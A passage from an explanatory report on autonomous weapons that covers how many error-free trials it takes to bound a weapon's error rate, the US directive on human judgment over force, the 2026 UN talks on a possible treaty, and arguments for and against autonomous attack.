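In a single square kilometre with five trucks, the chance would be about 0.5 percent. Delay also enlarges the search area. After ten minutes, a truck moving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the area is four times as large, though roads limit where the truck can go.

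These limits are much easier to meet in the deep ocean than on a village road. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, lay anchored to the ocean floor, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo without a person's approval. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

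### How many tests it takes

Suppose a weapon attacks a non-target with probability p each time it meets one. The chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound tightens slowly:

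| Trials without an error | Error rate is below this, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a weapon's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if it makes no errors, and about 4,700 if it makes one. Even a weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

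Independent trials are hard to produce. Video at 30 frames a second yields 3,000 images of a truck in 100 seconds, but they amount to little more than one trial. If testers photograph 30 trucks 100 times each, and the errors depend mainly on the truck, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound on the error rate is about 1 in 10.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, and day and night make 40 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly across them, each combination gets 75, which is enough to show only that the error rate there is below about 4 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take 120,000 trials. Testers can run that many in simulation, but a simulated village contains only the kinds of truck, weather and disguise that its programmers thought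 to include, and an opponent may try something they left out.

Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 can be too high if each object counts as a trial. In the earlier example, software examined 990 non-targets around one village, so at that rate it would make about one mistaken attack per village. Retraining the software can change its behaviour, so testers can't assume the old result holds for the new version. Engineers retrained Maven's software overnight when it failed to find Russian tanks in Ukraine, and nobody could complete 3,000 independent field trials in that time.

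Claims that a weapon is safer than a person also cannot be checked against a reliable figure for human performance, because there is no public count of the mistakes that crews catch.

### What the American directive requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in or on the loop. CNAS noted in 2021 that the original 2012 version didn't require one either. The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. The department makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive's policy statement gives no numerical threshold.

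Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or environment requires a new review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt if they engage only "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this exemption when they defend against missiles. American crews were using these systems when they shot down the Tornado and the Iranian airliner, both objects with people aboard.

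The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both object that the directive doesn't explain the word "appropriate". Its wording could cover a crew that studies each truck, but also a commander who sends a weapon like LOCAAS to search 62 square miles for launchers and judges only the kind of target, the place and the time, without seeing any truck. The directive also doesn't say how much time or information the person needs. This vagueness allows for different situations, since a ship facing twenty missiles can't work like a crew watching a village, but it makes it hard for an outsider to say that a weapon has broken the rule.

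Definitions of autonomy cause similar trouble. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions, each of which can pick out an armoured vehicle by itself. According to CNAS, the Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of targets. Those targets can be spread over 15 acres, or about six hectares. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover the chain of software that leads to an attack. It would then include systems like Maven, where the most important mistake may happen long before anyone launches a weapon.

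The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether a new version has appeared. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim of the memorandum is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. Cutting 3,000 error-free trials to 300 would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which supports the concern about testing.

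The judgment rule may already be weaker. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that a Pentagon memo on AI in January "apparently removed" it. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write human judgment into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, adds that the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. This could be more useful than the judgment requirement, because the reports would begin to show how often such weapons go wrong.

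### The UN talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed on something weaker than a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The United States preferred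 voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. The Swiss chair called the compromise a significant step forward, while the campaigners called it watered down, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Three days later, the president of the ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

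### The case for and against autonomous attack

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) would allow autonomous weapons in some places but not in close ground combat. He led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's location, and he authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he wouldn't let it decide. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and in his view telling these apart takes judgment that more data won't supply. He expects fewer problems at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter.

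He is right about what sensors can detect, but the record at sea and in the air is worse than his distinction suggests. The Iranian airliner, the Tornado, the Navy jets of 2003 and 2024 and the freighter Jagvivek were all easy to detect in open sky or on open water, but they were misidentified. Still, engineers have a better chance of fixing the problem in the air than on land, because aircraft, unlike barns, can identify themselves by radio.

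On the ground, Ramos's own case shows that human judgment can fail even when elite troops have good information. His argument gets better support from the helicopter crew in Afghanistan who looked again at two suspected bombers and saw that they were children.

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects well-designed weapons, with suitable limits and human oversight, to follow the law better than people do, because software doesn't get tired, hungry, frightened or angry. Uncrewed aircraft can also stay over a target for longer, which allows as much time as necessary to confirm it. He adds that rivals such as Russia and China will build these weapons anyway, so a ban would mainly restrain the countries that obey it.

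Fear contributed to several of the failures. The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado within about a minute because they thought it was a missile coming to kill them, and the Kunduz crew had moved to a less accurate orbit because they believed someone had fired at them. An aircraft with nobody aboard could have waited or stayed close, even if a person was controlling it from far away. Mistakes also happened without fear. In Kabul, the people watching were in no danger and had eight hours, but they still chose the wrong car, and the Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado before the crew did.

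Deptula gives no error rates for autonomous weapons. As an example from his own command, he cites a decision to drop bombs without explosives on Iraqi air defences near protected sites. This shows how accuracy can spare civilians once people have identified both the air defences and the protected sites. He also argues that autonomous weapons aren't indiscriminate because by definition they select targets, but a weapon that selects targets could still choose the wrong ones, such as school buses.

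Ukrainian drone developers want autonomy for a more practical reason. Jamming can cut the link before a drone reaches its target, but the drone may still hit if it can finish the attack alone. Yet the developers report that automatic targeting misses camouflaged targets. These misses don't harm civilians directly, but they tempt users to lower the detection threshold, which would make the system mistake more tractors and delivery vans for targets.

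Much of what these developers want doesn't require giving up human approval. If a pilot picks the target and the drone only holds the lock after the link fails, a person has still approved the attack. The main added risks are that the lock slips or that somebody walks into view. A drone that searches for a new target after losing its link would have to meet nearly all of the seven requirements with nobody able to stop it.

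Not all supporters of binding rules want the same ones. JURIST describes Stop Killer Robots as seeking prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC as seeking rules that keep "meaningful human control". A strong argument for both is that software repeats its mistakes. If one crew misidentifies a truck, the next crew may have doubts, but 1,000 weapons running the same program may all make the same mistake. Responsibility is also harder to assign. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision had been his. After an autonomous attack, the programmer, the tester and the commander could each blame somebody else.

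A rule requiring a person's approval would have preserved the abort near Mosul, but it would not have prevented the attacks in Kunduz, Kabul or Minab, because people approved all three. The word "meaningful" could turn out to be as vague as "appropriate". If a treaty accepted any approval, an officer could satisfy it by pressing a button every 20 seconds. To catch the errors people have made, the treaty would have to specify what the person must be able to see, how much time they must have and that they are free to refuse.
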